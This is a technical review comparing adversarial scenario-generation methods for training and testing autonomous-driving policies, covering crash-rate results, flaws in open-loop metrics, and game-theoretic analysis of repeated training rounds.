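Across the three TD3 experiments, CAT's gain was roughly 5 to 15 points under attack and 3 to 6 points in ordinary traffic, with the original figures at the top of both ranges. None of the three showed a clear loss of route completion.

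### Larger gains from later methods

AlignADV, which adds a filter for solvable scenarios and picks scenes by predicted failure, cut the crash rate to 11.8% in ordinary traffic and 31.4% under attack. These rates are 37% and 22% lower than with training on recorded traffic alone. Route completion rose by about six percentage points on both tests, to 79.3% and 71.7%. The crash rates were also 26% and 12% lower than in the team's own run of CAT.

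Mei and colleagues also report that their method needed 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT to reach a crash rate below 16% in ordinary traffic. This figure depends heavily on the threshold, which is almost exactly CAT's final crash rate of 15.95%, a level CAT reached only near the end of training. The step count also excludes the preparation before training, in which the rule-based expert has to drive thousands of candidate scenarios and the network that predicts success needs recorded runs from policies saved at many stages of earlier training.

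The largest gains come from *LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project with the same first author. CAT takes its attacker from the dataset's labels, whereas LLM-attacker uses a language model to write a program that selects the attackers, and to revise it based on how often the attacks succeed. LLM-attacker then chooses the attackers' paths using a version of CAT's scoring. The training set combined 385 recorded scenes with attacked versions of them, and the test used another 100.

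A policy trained against two such attackers crashed in 8.8% of ordinary scenes, compared with 22.6% for a policy trained on recorded traffic, a 61% reduction. With one attacker in the test scene, the rates were 18.0% and 40.3%, a 55% reduction, and with two attackers they were 23.8% and 45.1%, a 47% reduction. Training against a single attacker reduced the crash rate by 41%, 43% and 34% in the same three tests.

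The single-attacker version differs from CAT mainly in which vehicle attacks, yet its gain under attack was about four times CAT's in the AlignADV re-run. The two baseline policies did almost equally badly under attack, at 40.3% in both papers, so an unusually weak baseline does not explain the difference. Choosing a better attacker may help. But the same program chose the attacking vehicles in training and in the attacked tests, which gave the LLM-attacker policies an advantage that the baseline lacked. They had no such advantage in ordinary traffic, where their relative gain was just as large.

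Mei and colleagues ran each training set-up three times with the same random seed, so the reported spread may understate how much results would vary across seeds. Even so, the baseline varied a lot. Their plus-or-minus figures are half of the variance, an unusual choice that makes them hard to compare with those in other papers. The halving of crashes is too large to dismiss as noise, but the exact percentage is not a reliable estimate of the method's effect.

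Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Adv-BMT*, generate attacks differently. They place a new vehicle in the scene at the moment of a collision and use a motion model to work out backwards how it got there. They state that training on these scenes reduces the collision rate per episode by 20% compared with previous work. That work used other ways of generating attacks, so the 20% does not measure the gain over training on recorded traffic. Two of the four authors, Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou, also worked on CAT.

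### Fine-tuning planners

All of these policies learned to drive by reinforcement learning in the simulator and drove poorly at first. A planner that has already learned from human driving is closer to what a company might want to improve. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports results for two such planners. PlanTF proposes several paths and scores them, while SMART builds a path piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. The researchers fine-tuned both with GRPO on ADV-0's attacks.

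Averaged over five tests, four of which contain attacks, the crash rate fell by 26% for PlanTF, from 35.7% to 26.3%, and by 23% for SMART, from 39.6% to 30.5%. In ordinary recorded traffic, it fell by only about 10% for each planner, from 22.0% to 19.9% for PlanTF and from 25.5% to 23.0% for SMART. These falls of 2.1 and 2.5 percentage points are about as large as the spread between runs. On CAT's attacks, which neither planner was fine-tuned on, the crash rate fell by 29% for PlanTF and 28% for SMART.

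The comparison also lacks the most useful control, a version of PlanTF fine-tuned with GRPO on recorded traffic alone, which would show how much of the 26% came from the attacks. It compares each planner before and after fine-tuning, which added reinforcement learning and attacks at the same time. Driving in the simulator with a penalty for each collision might improve an imitation-trained planner even without attacks, just as most of P3's improvement was available without an adversary.

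Fine-tuning also changed how the planners drive. The researchers scored each planner's chosen path over the next two seconds, with a heavy penalty for collisions, a lighter one for leaving the road, and a small one for departing from 10 metres per second. The collision penalty shrank by 69% for PlanTF and 52% for SMART. The speed penalty grew by 19% and 8%, which the researchers attribute to more conservative speeds. But planned progress along the road rose by 16% for PlanTF and 14% for SMART, which doesn't fit well with that explanation, since a planner that was simply slowing down would make less progress. Perhaps the fine-tuned planners vary their speed more, braking harder near other cars and driving faster elsewhere.

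Even after fine-tuning, both planners did slightly worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning from the start. The paper suggests two reasons. A planner that learned by imitation has little experience of the unusual positions an attack forces it into. It also commits to a path, so it reacts later than a policy that sets the steering and brakes at every step.

### Avoiding crashes by driving less

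Training on rule-based attacks in CAT's experiment cut crashes under attack to 30.3%, about two percentage points above CAT's rate, and led to lower crash rates than the fixed pool on both tests. But the resulting policy covered only 62.4% of its route in ordinary traffic, down from 72.9%, and Zhang and colleagues call it over-conservative.

One way to correct for this is to divide the crash rate by the route completion, which gives crashes per full route driven. The result is approximate because the routes differ in length. For the baseline policy in ordinary traffic it is 0.199 / 0.729, or about 27 crashes per 100 full routes. For the policy trained on rule-based attacks it is 25, so the apparent gain of 22% shrinks to 8%.

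| Training | Fall in crashes per scene, ordinary traffic | Fall in crashes per route's worth of driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based attacks | 22% | 8% |
| Fixed pool of CAT attacks | 14% | 9% |
| CAT on the fly | 32% | 32% |
| AlignADV | 37% | 41% |
| LLM-attacker, one attacker | 41% | 44% |
| LLM-attacker, two attackers | 61% | 61% |
| Two attackers chosen by kinetic field | 14% | rise of 4% |

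The last row comes from the LLM-attacker experiments, in which Mei and colleagues also chose the two attackers with an existing formula, the kinetic field, which ranks vehicles by how strongly their motion affects the ego vehicle's safety. The policy trained against these attackers crashed in fewer scenes than the baseline, but it completed only 61.9% of its route, compared with the baseline's 74.5%, and was no safer per distance driven. Its route completion varied widely between runs, so one bad run may have lowered the average. The attackers chosen by formula were only slightly less successful than those chosen by the language model's program, and their acceleration was if anything closer to that of real traffic, so neither measure would have predicted the poor training result.

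Dividing by route completion is inconclusive, because route completion itself depends on crashes. A crash normally ends the episode, so a policy that avoids one can drive the rest of the route. If crashes happened halfway along the route on average, avoiding 6.5 crashes per 100 scenes should have raised CAT's route completion in ordinary traffic by about three points, but it fell by 0.4. The policy may be driving slightly more cautiously in the scenes without a crash, but the runs vary by about two points, so the result may equally be chance.

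The same reasoning gives a clearer answer for the two versions of LLM-attacker. Assuming again that crashes happen halfway along the route, the baseline policy completed about 82% of the route in ordinary scenes where it did not crash, compared with about 83% for the policy trained against one attacker and about 78% for the policy trained against two. Part of the extra safety from adding the second attacker therefore seems to come from more cautious driving. Mei and colleagues also suggest caution as the reason the two-attacker policy crashes less but covers less of its route. Such estimates would be unnecessary if papers reported route completion separately for scenes without a crash.

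In the extreme case, the policy stops altogether, as happened with ChatScene, a 2024 system that turns written descriptions of traffic situations into simulations. According to its supplement, long training led the policy to stop, and the researchers kept the saved version with the lowest collision rate. On its own, that rule will tend to favour whichever version drives least.

### How training teaches caution

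A policy approaching an intersection usually cannot predict whether the other car will attack, so training favors driving that suits the overall mix of training scenes. That mix contains far more attacks than real traffic does. Whether this makes the policy overly cautious depends on how it can still respond once an attack begins.

In a made-up example, a full route is worth 10 points. The policy can hang back until the other car has gone, which always earns 7 points, or it can keep its speed, which earns 10 in ordinary traffic. Under an attack that leaves no escape at that speed, keeping its speed earns only 2. If a share *q* of the training episodes contains such an attack, the two choices earn on average

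*keeping speed: 10 − 8q*

*hanging back: 7*

Hanging back becomes the better choice once *q* exceeds 3/8. The policy then hangs back in ordinary traffic too, where this loses 3 points per scene and brings no benefit.

Now suppose that braking at the right moment gets the car through the attack with 9 points. Once the policy has learned to do this, keeping its speed earns 10 − *q*, which is more than 7 however common the attacks are. The reward therefore favours learning the manoeuvre over driving slowly.

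Hanging back avoids the collision in the first attack, but if points correspond to distance, it covers only 70% of the route. AlignADV's test requires 85%, so it would classify the attack as unsolvable. The threshold therefore removes scenes in which only excessive caution avoids a collision.

Mei and colleagues instead attribute the caution to the missing learning signal in unavoidable crashes, but that alone does not explain it. When the policy's actions can't change the outcome, training on the scene favors careful driving no more than reckless driving, and mainly adds noise and wastes time. A policy learns caution from scenes where holding back early helps but reacting late does not.

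The size of the collision penalty should matter too. The simulator awards a point per metre and by default deducts 1 point for a collision, so a policy that drives 40 metres and crashes earns more than one that stops safely after 20. Under that reward, stopping permanently is a poor strategy even in a scene with no escape, though slowing down to let an attacker pass can still increase the reward. Raising the penalty to reduce crashes makes stopping a better strategy, so a team that does this would need to watch route completion more closely.

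Mei and colleagues tested filtering by training policies on CAT's attacks with and without the filter, choosing scenes at random in both cases. Filtering lowered the crash rate from 16.0% to 14.8% in ordinary traffic and from 35.8% to 33.3% under attack. Route completion rose by a little over two points on each test, to 77.8% and 70.1%, so the policy did not reduce crashes by driving less. This fits the idea that policies learn avoidance from solvable scenes.

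The effect is small, however, at about one fewer crash in ordinary traffic and two or three fewer under attack across 98 test scenes. Choosing scenes by predicted failure then lowered the crash rate in ordinary traffic by more, from 14.8% to 11.8%, and the rate under attack by a further two percentage points.

The comparison also gives little support to the claim that unsolvable scenes had made the policy too cautious. The policy trained on unfiltered attacks completed more of its route than the one trained on recorded traffic (75.7% against 73.7%), so by that measure the unfiltered attacks had not made it over-cautious, perhaps because only about 4% of the candidate paths were unsolvable. A more direct test would raise the share of unsolvable scenes step by step and record when route completion starts to fall. CAT's rule-based attacks, which put a car in the ego vehicle's way without any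 traffic prior, may have raised that share unintentionally, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of those attacks a better driver could have survived.

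## Performance against attacks and test sets not used in training

Zhang and colleagues measured CAT's gain on recordings that the policy had never driven, but the attacks came from the same generator used in training. This test shows that the policy has not simply memorised its training scenes. The policy may still have learned patterns specific to that generator, such as the tendency of CAT's attacker to strike early.

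A gain that holds against attacks from a different generator in the same simulator can show that the policy has learned something about avoiding cars in general. This evidence is stronger when the generators differ more. CAT and SAGE, for example, both choose from paths proposed by the same motion-prediction network, so training against one may expose a policy to attacks similar to the other's.

A different simulator or benchmark changes much more, including the scenes, their appearance and usually the people who designed the dangerous scenarios. A gain that persists despite these changes is better evidence than any result from the original simulator. When the gain disappears, the reason is harder to identify, because the planner may have misjudged the danger or may not have recognised the other car at all.

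### An early test across generators

*VCAT* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2024) simulates two cars meeting at a junction in highway-env, a simple simulator. An attacker first learns by reinforcement learning to make a fixed driving policy crash. The attacker then stays fixed while the driving policy learns to cope with it. VCAT gives the attacker a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, to stop it from repeating one successful trick.

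Across three junction scenarios, VCAT-trained policies crashed in 1–3% of episodes with a randomly placed car and in 3–11% against an attacker trained with TD3. Against VCAT's attacker, crash rates were 18–92% for policies trained with randomly placed cars or against an attacker trained with DDPG, another standard algorithm. Cai and colleagues conclude that VCAT training generalises better.

However, the rival methods faced a hard test in this comparison, while part of VCAT's test was easy. The original driving policy crashed in only 1–2% of episodes with a randomly placed car, leaving almost nothing to improve. The TD3 result at the right-turn junction is more informative. TD3's attacker was slightly stronger there than VCAT's, which made the original policy crash in 23.8% of episodes, yet the VCAT-trained policy crashed in only 10.8% against TD3. This looks like real transfer, but Cai and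 colleagues do not report how VCAT-trained policies do against VCAT's own attacker, so it is unclear how much protection they lose when the attacker changes.

### ADV-0's grid of training methods and tests

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compares policies trained in five ways: on recorded traffic, on heuristic attacks, on CAT's attacks, and on two versions of ADV-0, one with a fixed generator and one that retrains the generator as the policy improves. It tests every policy in recorded traffic and against four attacks, including SAGE, which none of the policies had trained on. Each crash rate below is an average over six reinforcement-learning algorithms with five random seeds each.

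| Trained on | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Heuristic attacks | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% | 32.0% |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| CAT attacks | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0, fixed generator | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 25.8% |
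| ADV-0, retrained generator | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 24.0% |

Every kind of adversarial training lowered the average crash rate on every test. CAT lowered the overall average by 13%, and the full version of ADV-0 lowered it by 25%. Average route completion also rose, from 64.4% to 67.6% with CAT and 71.0% with ADV-0, so these policies did not become safer by driving less.

The researchers say that the older methods often do well against their own attacks and get worse against unfamiliar ones. The averages do not show this. Under CAT's attacks, CAT-trained policies crashed in 31.3% of scenes and heuristic-trained policies in 31.1%. Under heuristic attacks, the CAT-trained policies did better, at 26.1% against 27.9%. One way to measure a home advantage is to take the gap between the two kinds of policy under CAT's attacks and subtract the gap under heuristic attacks:

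*(31.3 − 31.1) − (26.1 − 27.9) = 2.0 percentage points*

The result would be negative if each method protected best against its own attacks. Its standard error, based on the variation between seeds, is about one point, so the data show no sign of such a pattern. For five of the six algorithms, training on CAT's attacks protected better against heuristic attacks than training on heuristic attacks did. With TD3, policies trained on heuristic attacks crashed more often under those attacks than policies trained only on recorded traffic (30.5% against 28.0%).

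ADV-0's lead over CAT is about the same under all four kinds of attack. The full version's crash rate was lower than CAT's by 4.3 percentage points under ADV-0's own attacks, 4.2 under CAT's, and 4.4 under both SAGE's and the heuristic ones. This supports the claim that ADV-0 produces more robust policies, but not the explanation that its rivals overfit to their own attacks. More likely, policies trained with any of these methods learn much the same general skills, such as leaving more room or braking sooner, and learn them better with ADV-0.

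Retraining the generator helped less consistently. It lowered the overall average crash rate from 25.8% to 24.0%, but more than half of that improvement came from TD3, whose average fell from 31.4% to 25.5%. The average for the other five algorithms fell by about one point. Under SAGE's attacks, retraining the generator lowered the average crash rate by only 0.7 points, and the fixed generator produced the better policy for three of the six algorithms.

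The four attacks are also less varied than they look, because three rely on a traffic prior and the fourth, the heuristic attack, is surprisingly mild here. It caused collisions in 69.6% of scenes in the paper's comparison of attack strength, but in this grid even policies trained on recorded traffic crashed in only 31.0%. The researchers may have aimed the attacks differently in the two experiments. The grid does not show how these policies would cope with the much stronger version.

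Fine-tuning on ADV-0's attacks also made two planners crash less often under SAGE's attacks, though the improvement was slightly smaller. PlanTF's crash rate fell by 30% under ADV-0's attacks and by 25% under SAGE's. SMART's fell by 26% and 21%, respectively.

### CriticalScenes: staged dangers in reconstructed streets

The policies in ADV-0's grid do not take images as input. Two 2026 studies fine-tuned camera-based planners on generated scenes and tested them on NeuroNCAP, which uses a different renderer from those used for either study's training scenes.

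*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) rebuilds ordinary nuScenes recordings as 3D models in which individual cars can be moved. Its program picks a point 5 to 15 seconds ahead on the ego vehicle's recorded path and plans a drivable route that brings another car there at the same moment. It then plans a swerve or a stop that lets the ego vehicle avoid the collision, and uses this as the training target. Like CAT's fixed pool, the attacks target the path that the human driver took. The generator uses no information from the planner.

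The team fine-tuned two planners, UniAD and SparseDrive, on 100 generated and 100 real scenes, leaving the perception layers unchanged. SparseDrive plans from a fixed set of typical paths, called anchors, with six each for turning left, going straight and turning right. The team added nine evasive anchors taken from the generated escape paths. It then ran each version of each planner 2,000 times on NeuroNCAP.

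| Planner | All collisions | Oncoming vehicle | Stationary vehicle | Crossing vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD, original | 66.7% | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% |
| UniAD, fine-tuned | 65.2% | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% |
| SparseDrive, original | 52.7% | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% |
| SparseDrive, new anchors only | 57.0% | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% |
| SparseDrive, new anchors and fine-tuned | 28.2% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% |

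SparseDrive's collision rate fell by almost half, while UniAD's barely changed. The new anchors hurt performance until the planner had learned when to use them, so having more paths does not by itself explain the improvement. But two controls are missing: SparseDrive fine-tuned with its original 18 anchors, and either planner fine-tuned on the 100 real scenes alone.

Theocharous and colleagues also report SparseDrive's results after the second of five passes through the training data, because its closed-loop performance peaked there. NeuroNCAP is the only closed-loop test they describe, so they probably used it both to choose this version and to measure its final performance. That would make 28.2% somewhat optimistic, although choosing the best of five versions is unlikely to explain a 24-point fall.

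### Attacks aimed at one planner

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) first examined why camera-based planners crash. In about 96% of the NeuroNCAP collisions of both the SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive planners, the planner had detected the other car beforehand. The team therefore looked for scenes that exploit weaknesses in each planner's decisions rather than in its vision.

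Searching with the real planner would require a lot of computation, because it needs images and a single six-camera clip takes about 1.4 GPU-hours to render. The team instead copied the planning head, the part of the network that turns perceived features into a path, and added a small network that converts the true positions of road users into the features the head takes as input. This copy, called a distilled surrogate, plans without images, so the team can calculate how a change in another car's steering or acceleration would affect the plan.

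The surrogates are only roughly accurate. On ordinary nuScenes scenes, the real planners collided in 60–67% of the cases where their surrogates predicted a collision, compared with about 1.5% of cases overall. The surrogates also missed nearly half of the real planners' collisions. Such misses matter less in a search for attacks than in a safety test, because a missed weakness only means one fewer attack.

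The search steers the attacker towards the surrogate's planned path and spreads the attacks over different timings and approach angles. A separate program then searches for an escape without using any planner. It drops the scene if the ego vehicle cannot stay at least four metres clear after a one-second reaction delay. This filter removed 15% of attacks. The team rendered the remaining 50 scenes for each planner and mixed them with ordinary driving for fine-tuning.

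For comparison, Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned both planners on 50 scenes of three other kinds, using the same renderer and training recipe. In the recovery scenes, the ego vehicle begins off course and has to return, with no attacker present. The rule-based scenes put a scripted stationary or oncoming vehicle in its way. The third kind follows Challenger, an existing generator of adversarial driving videos. In these scenes, another car passes close by without targeting any particular planner, and the training target is the recorded drive, which does not react to that car.

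| Fine-tuned on | SparseDrive, NeuroNCAP collisions | DiffusionDrive, NeuroNCAP collisions | DiffusionDrive, open-loop Challenger collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (original planner) | 28.0% | 37.5% | 1.67% |
| Recovery scenes | 23.8% | 34.7% | 0.86% |
| Rule-based scenes | 17.9% | 34.3% | 0.78% |
| Challenger-style scenes | 19.1% | 38.8% | 0.63% |
| Scenes aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% | not reported |
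| Scenes aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% | 1.02% |

Fine-tuning each planner on scenes aimed at it roughly halved its collision rate, with a fall of 15.8 points for SparseDrive and 18.3 for DiffusionDrive. Fine-tuning on the recovery scenes, a control with no attacker, lowered the rates by 4.2 and 2.8 points respectively. All these results are averages of three runs, and DiffusionDrive's 19.2% collision rate after fine-tuning on scenes aimed at it has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Even so, each planner did better in every run fine-tuned on its own scenes than in any run fine-tuned on the other planner's scenes.

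Some of the advantage of targeted scenes over rule-based ones comes from better escape paths. When the team replaced the training targets in the rule-based scenes with escape paths from its own program, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. Better escape paths account for about 3.5 points of the 15-point difference, and the attacks themselves for most of the rest. DiffusionDrive also reached 30.8% after training on scenes aimed at SparseDrive, so attacks aimed at another planner helped it no more than rule-based scenes with the better escape paths.

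The two NeuroNCAP studies report different crash rates for the original SparseDrive. Theocharous and colleagues measured 52.7% and Seyam and colleagues 28.0%, and neither team explains the gap. Much of it involves stationary vehicles. Before fine-tuning, the planner hit them in 56.3% of runs in the first study but scored 4.9 out of 5 in that category in the second. The teams must have run the planner or the benchmark differently, so the crash rates after fine-tuning, 28.2% and 12.2%, are not comparable, and only the change within each study means much.

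### Why open-loop scores misled

Theocharous and colleagues also ran an open-loop test on 20 generated scenes from recordings they had not used for fine-tuning. The average distance between UniAD's plans and the reference escape three seconds ahead fell from 16.8 to 2.0 metres, and its collision rate fell from 9.6% to 3.6%. SparseDrive's distance rose from 2.0 to 2.4 metres, while its collision rate fell from 10.8% to 7.7%. By these numbers alone, UniAD gained far more from the training than SparseDrive, the opposite of the NeuroNCAP result.

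One problem is that only one answer counts as correct under the distance score, so a planner that brakes safely where the reference swerves scores poorly. Another is that the team rendered the images from positions along the escape path. The images may therefore show the view from a car that is already swerving or braking, and the planner can score well by continuing that manoeuvre. On NeuroNCAP, it has to start the manoeuvre itself and then deal with the results of its own earlier plans.

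UniAD's result before fine-tuning is also suspicious. It was already 7.2 metres from the reference after one second, while even full braking changes a car's position by only 4 or 5 metres in that time. Some of its large improvement may therefore come from adapting to the generated data rather than from learning to avoid collisions.

The Challenger test that Seyam and colleagues used has a different flaw. It compares the plan with the recorded drive, and Challenger discards any scene in which the recorded drive would be unsafe. A planner could therefore get a perfect score by repeating the recorded drive and ignoring the other car. DiffusionDrive learned something close to this from the Challenger-style scenes, which gave it the lowest open-loop collision rate in the table and the highest collision rate on NeuroNCAP. The Challenger test also used the same generator as the training scenes,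 so its results are weak evidence of performance against unfamiliar attacks.

Both teams nevertheless rely on open-loop scores to check that ordinary driving has not suffered. On regular nuScenes scenes, training on CriticalScenes increased SparseDrive's distance from the human driver's path three seconds ahead from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. In the study by Seyam and colleagues, these scores hardly changed. Neither team ran its planners closed-loop in ordinary traffic, so it remains unclear whether either set of scores reflects how well the retrained planners drive there.

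### Why the same scenes help one planner more

Theocharous and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the new anchors gave SparseDrive ready-made evasive manoeuvres, whereas UniAD had to fit the new behaviour into its existing network. The extra anchors are probably not essential, since Seyam and colleagues halved SparseDrive's collision rate by training only its existing planning layers. A planner with any fixed set of anchors may still be easier to retrain.

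Poor vision is unlikely to explain UniAD's result, because before fine-tuning it detected the other car in 91.5% of NeuroNCAP observations, close to SparseDrive's 93.5%. A shortage of relevant examples is also unlikely, because UniAD's collision rate with oncoming vehicles rose from 90.2% to 94.0% even though three quarters of the generated training scenes were head-on. The remaining possibilities are the way UniAD plans and its training settings. Theocharous and colleagues chose the best point to stop training SparseDrive, but they do not mention doing the same for UniAD.

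SparseDrive may also be easy to improve. Retraining on each kind of scene that Seyam and colleagues tried lowered its collision rate by 4 to 16 points. DiffusionDrive improved by at most 7 points when the scenes were not aimed at it. The attacks that worked against DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those that worked against SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and cars braking in front. Almost any set of dangerous scenes will probably help a planner with such varied weaknesses.

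DiffusionDrive also trained at a tenth of SparseDrive's learning rate, which could have weakened the effect of the less relevant scenes. But it still gained 18 points on its own scenes at that rate.

### How new the test dangers were

CriticalScenes trains on crossing and head-on conflicts, some of them with a stationary car, which closely match all three of NeuroNCAP's types of danger. SparseDrive's improvement therefore carried over to a new renderer and new situations, but it was not tested on a new type of danger. Holger Caesar co-wrote both the CriticalScenes and NeuroNCAP papers.

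The scripted scenes in the study by Seyam and colleagues cover two of the three NeuroNCAP categories but helped DiffusionDrive very little, so resembling the benchmark is evidently not enough to produce a large gain.

DiffusionDrive's own training scenes provide the best evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar danger. They contained almost no head-on attacks, yet raised its score for oncoming vehicles from 3.22 to 3.86 out of 5. The rule-based scenes, which did include oncoming vehicles, raised it only to 3.30. SparseDrive's own scenes included head-on attacks but raised its oncoming score from 3.69 to only 4.01, less than the rule-based scenes (4.13) or the Challenger-style scenes (4.28). Nearly all of SparseDrive's advantage from targeted scenes came from crossing vehicles, where its score rose from 3.40 to 4.91.

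Both teams trained only on threats from a single vehicle. Their results do not show whether the planners would also be better at handling pedestrians, cyclists or two dangerous cars at once.

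## What a round of adversarial training is, and when repeated rounds converge

Theocharous et al. and Seyam et al. each generated one set of scenes and fine-tuned their planners on it once. A retrained planner still has weaknesses, perhaps new ones, so an obvious next step is to attack it again. Whether that helps depends on what is repeated, and papers use "iteration" or "round" for several unrelated processes.

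### What gets repeated

In the strict sense, a round begins when the generator attacks a finished policy and ends when the policy has been retrained, with no new attacks in between. Each round produces a policy and a set of attacks, so the team can later test any policy against any set. Hanselmann and colleagues completed one such round with KING. Theocharous and colleagues did not quite complete one, because their attacks target the human driver's path rather than the planner.

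On-the-fly training has no such boundaries. In CAT, the attack on a scene changes whenever the policy's last five runs through it change, while the motion-prediction network that proposes the paths stays the same. ADV-0 also updates the generator itself at regular intervals. Each interval could count as a round, but neither the policy nor the generator finishes training before the other is updated. A million training steps therefore does not correspond to any particular number of rounds.

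More passes over a fixed pool are also different because the policy meets the same attacks each time. Extra passes can improve how it handles those attacks, but they cannot expose a weakness it acquired during training. SparseDrive's best stopping point was after two passes, but this does not show how often to generate new attacks against it.

In *EvaDrive* (Jiao, Qian and colleagues, 2025), "rounds" take place while the car is driving. At each planning step, the planner proposes 64 paths, and a learned critic gives each path separate scores for qualities such as safety, comfort and progress. The planner discards any path that another path beats on at least one score and matches on the rest. It then generates new candidates from a sample of the remaining paths.

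With one round of this refinement, EvaDrive scores 93.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded traffic. Two rounds give 94.9, three give 94.8 and four give 93.6, while planning time rises from 45 to 145 milliseconds. Jiao and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the candidate paths becoming too similar. The network's weights stay the same throughout and no other vehicle acts as an attacker, so the optimum of two to three rounds applies only to refining a path and doesn't indicate how often to retrain a policy.

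EvaDrive also trains its planner adversarially, but against a critic that learns to score human driving above the planner's. Training alternates between the two, with five passes through the data for each, and runs for three cycles, or 30 passes in total. It uses no adversarial traffic either.

### A game in which every fix opens a gap

A small made-up game shows what can go wrong when a team repeats strict rounds. The ego vehicle can brake early or hold its speed, and another driver can cut in ahead of it or tailgate it. Early braking leaves room for a car that cuts in, but makes a rear-end collision with a tailgater more likely. The crash probabilities are as follows.

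| Ego vehicle | Other driver cuts in | Other driver tailgates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brakes early | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Holds speed | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The policy is trained to minimize the probability of a crash and the attacker to maximize it, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. A best response is the choice that does best against a fixed opponent. For example, the policy's best response is to brake when the attacker cuts in and to hold speed when it tailgates.

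Suppose the policy starts out braking early. The generator responds with tailgating, which causes a crash with probability 0.5. Retraining makes the policy hold its speed instead, and the crash probability drops to 0.1. The generator then switches to cutting in, which raises the probability to 0.6, and retraining makes the policy brake early again. After two rounds the policy is back where it started, and further rounds repeat the cycle indefinitely.

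Each retraining looks like a success because the crash probability falls from 0.5 or 0.6 to 0.1. A team that tested each policy only on the attacks that policy had just trained on would report a large gain in every round without making lasting progress.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. None of the four combinations in the table qualifies, because one side would always want to switch. An equilibrium does exist if both sides can choose at random. If the policy brakes with probability *p*, the crash probabilities under the two attacks are

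*cut-in: 0.1p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.5p*

*tailgating: 0.5p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.4p*

The two crash probabilities are equal when *p* is 5/9, at 29/90, or about 0.32. At any other *p*, one of the attacks gives a higher crash probability. The same calculation for the attacker gives a 4/9 chance of cutting in. The crash probability of 0.32 is the value of the game, meaning the lowest rate the policy can guarantee and the highest the attacker can force.

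More rounds cannot lower the policy's worst-case crash rate below this floor. The 0.1 measured after each retraining is lower only because the attacker has not responded yet. The floor applies when another driver always carries out one of the two attacks, so the crash rate in ordinary traffic could be far lower.

### Policies that cannot randomise, and policies that see more

Many driving policies cannot play the equilibrium mix. TD3, the algorithm used in CAT's experiments, trains a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. The best such a policy can guarantee in this game is 0.5, by always braking.

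Adding noise to the policy's actions does not solve this, because standard policies draw each action from a bell curve around a single value. A policy of this type cannot represent "brake hard or not at all". Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) explain a similar problem in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, where a robot walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. An adversary with a standard policy can produce wind from one side, or wind that cancels out on average, but not a strong, steady wind that might come from either side.

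Moderate braking may work better than choosing at random between full braking and none. If braking at half strength causes no more crashes than the average of full braking and none, and the same holds for other intermediate strengths, one fixed level of braking does at least as well as the random mix. Whether this condition holds on a given road depends on speeds and distances.

A policy that can see the gap behind it can hold its speed when someone is tailgating and brake otherwise, which lowers the crash probability to 0.1 under both attacks. Even if it misjudges the situation one time in ten, the probability is only 0.15 for a cut-in and 0.14 for tailgating. Retraining could not bring the crash probability this low for a policy without that information. The rule-based planner of Rempe and colleagues, which could not change lanes, had a similar limit on how far its crash rate could fall.

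### Cycling and forgetting

The policy in the game cycles because better protection against one attack means worse protection against the other. A neural network can also lose a skill it could have kept, which is called forgetting. A policy whose inputs include the gap behind the car can handle both attacks, but if a round of training contains only cut-ins, the updates may overwrite its response to tailgating. The two problems look alike in tests because in both an old attack starts working again.

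Keeping old attacks in the training pool, as AlignADV's scene library does to some extent, helps the driving model remember how to handle them. Algorithms such as TD3 and SAC also train on stored experience, whereas PPO discards its experience after each update. PPO may therefore be more prone to forgetting how to handle earlier attacks, unless they keep reappearing in training.

A larger pool does not remove a trade-off between scenarios that need opposite responses. If half the pool is cut-ins and half is tailgating, a policy that cannot see behind the car crashes in 30% of scenes if it always brakes and in 35% if it always holds speed. It therefore learns to always brake, and the next attacker tailgates and makes it crash half the time.

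To tell forgetting from a real trade-off, a team could train one policy on all the attacks so far. If this policy handles each attack as well as the specialised policies did, the earlier losses came from forgetting. If not, there may be a trade-off, but the network may also be too small or need longer training.

### Responding to the whole history

Fictitious play is a method for handling real trade-offs. Each side responds to the average of all the opponent's past moves instead of only the latest one. The generator attacks policies drawn at random from all past rounds, and the policy trains on attacks drawn at random from all past rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, these averages approach an equilibrium.

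Suppose the store starts with one braking policy and each round adds one attack and one policy. After two, four, six and eight rounds, braking policies make up 2/3, 3/5, 4/7 and 5/9 of its policies. If the ego vehicle draws a policy from the store at random, its worst-case crash probability at those points is 0.37, 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32. The mix then moves away from 5/9 again, but by less and less.

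Over these eight rounds, the newest policy still switches between braking and holding speed, as it did in the original cycle. Only the mix of stored policies gets close to equilibrium. A team that deployed just the newest policy would still have a worst case of 0.5 or 0.6. To benefit from the mix, the team would have to draw a stored policy at random for each encounter or train a single network to reproduce the mix.

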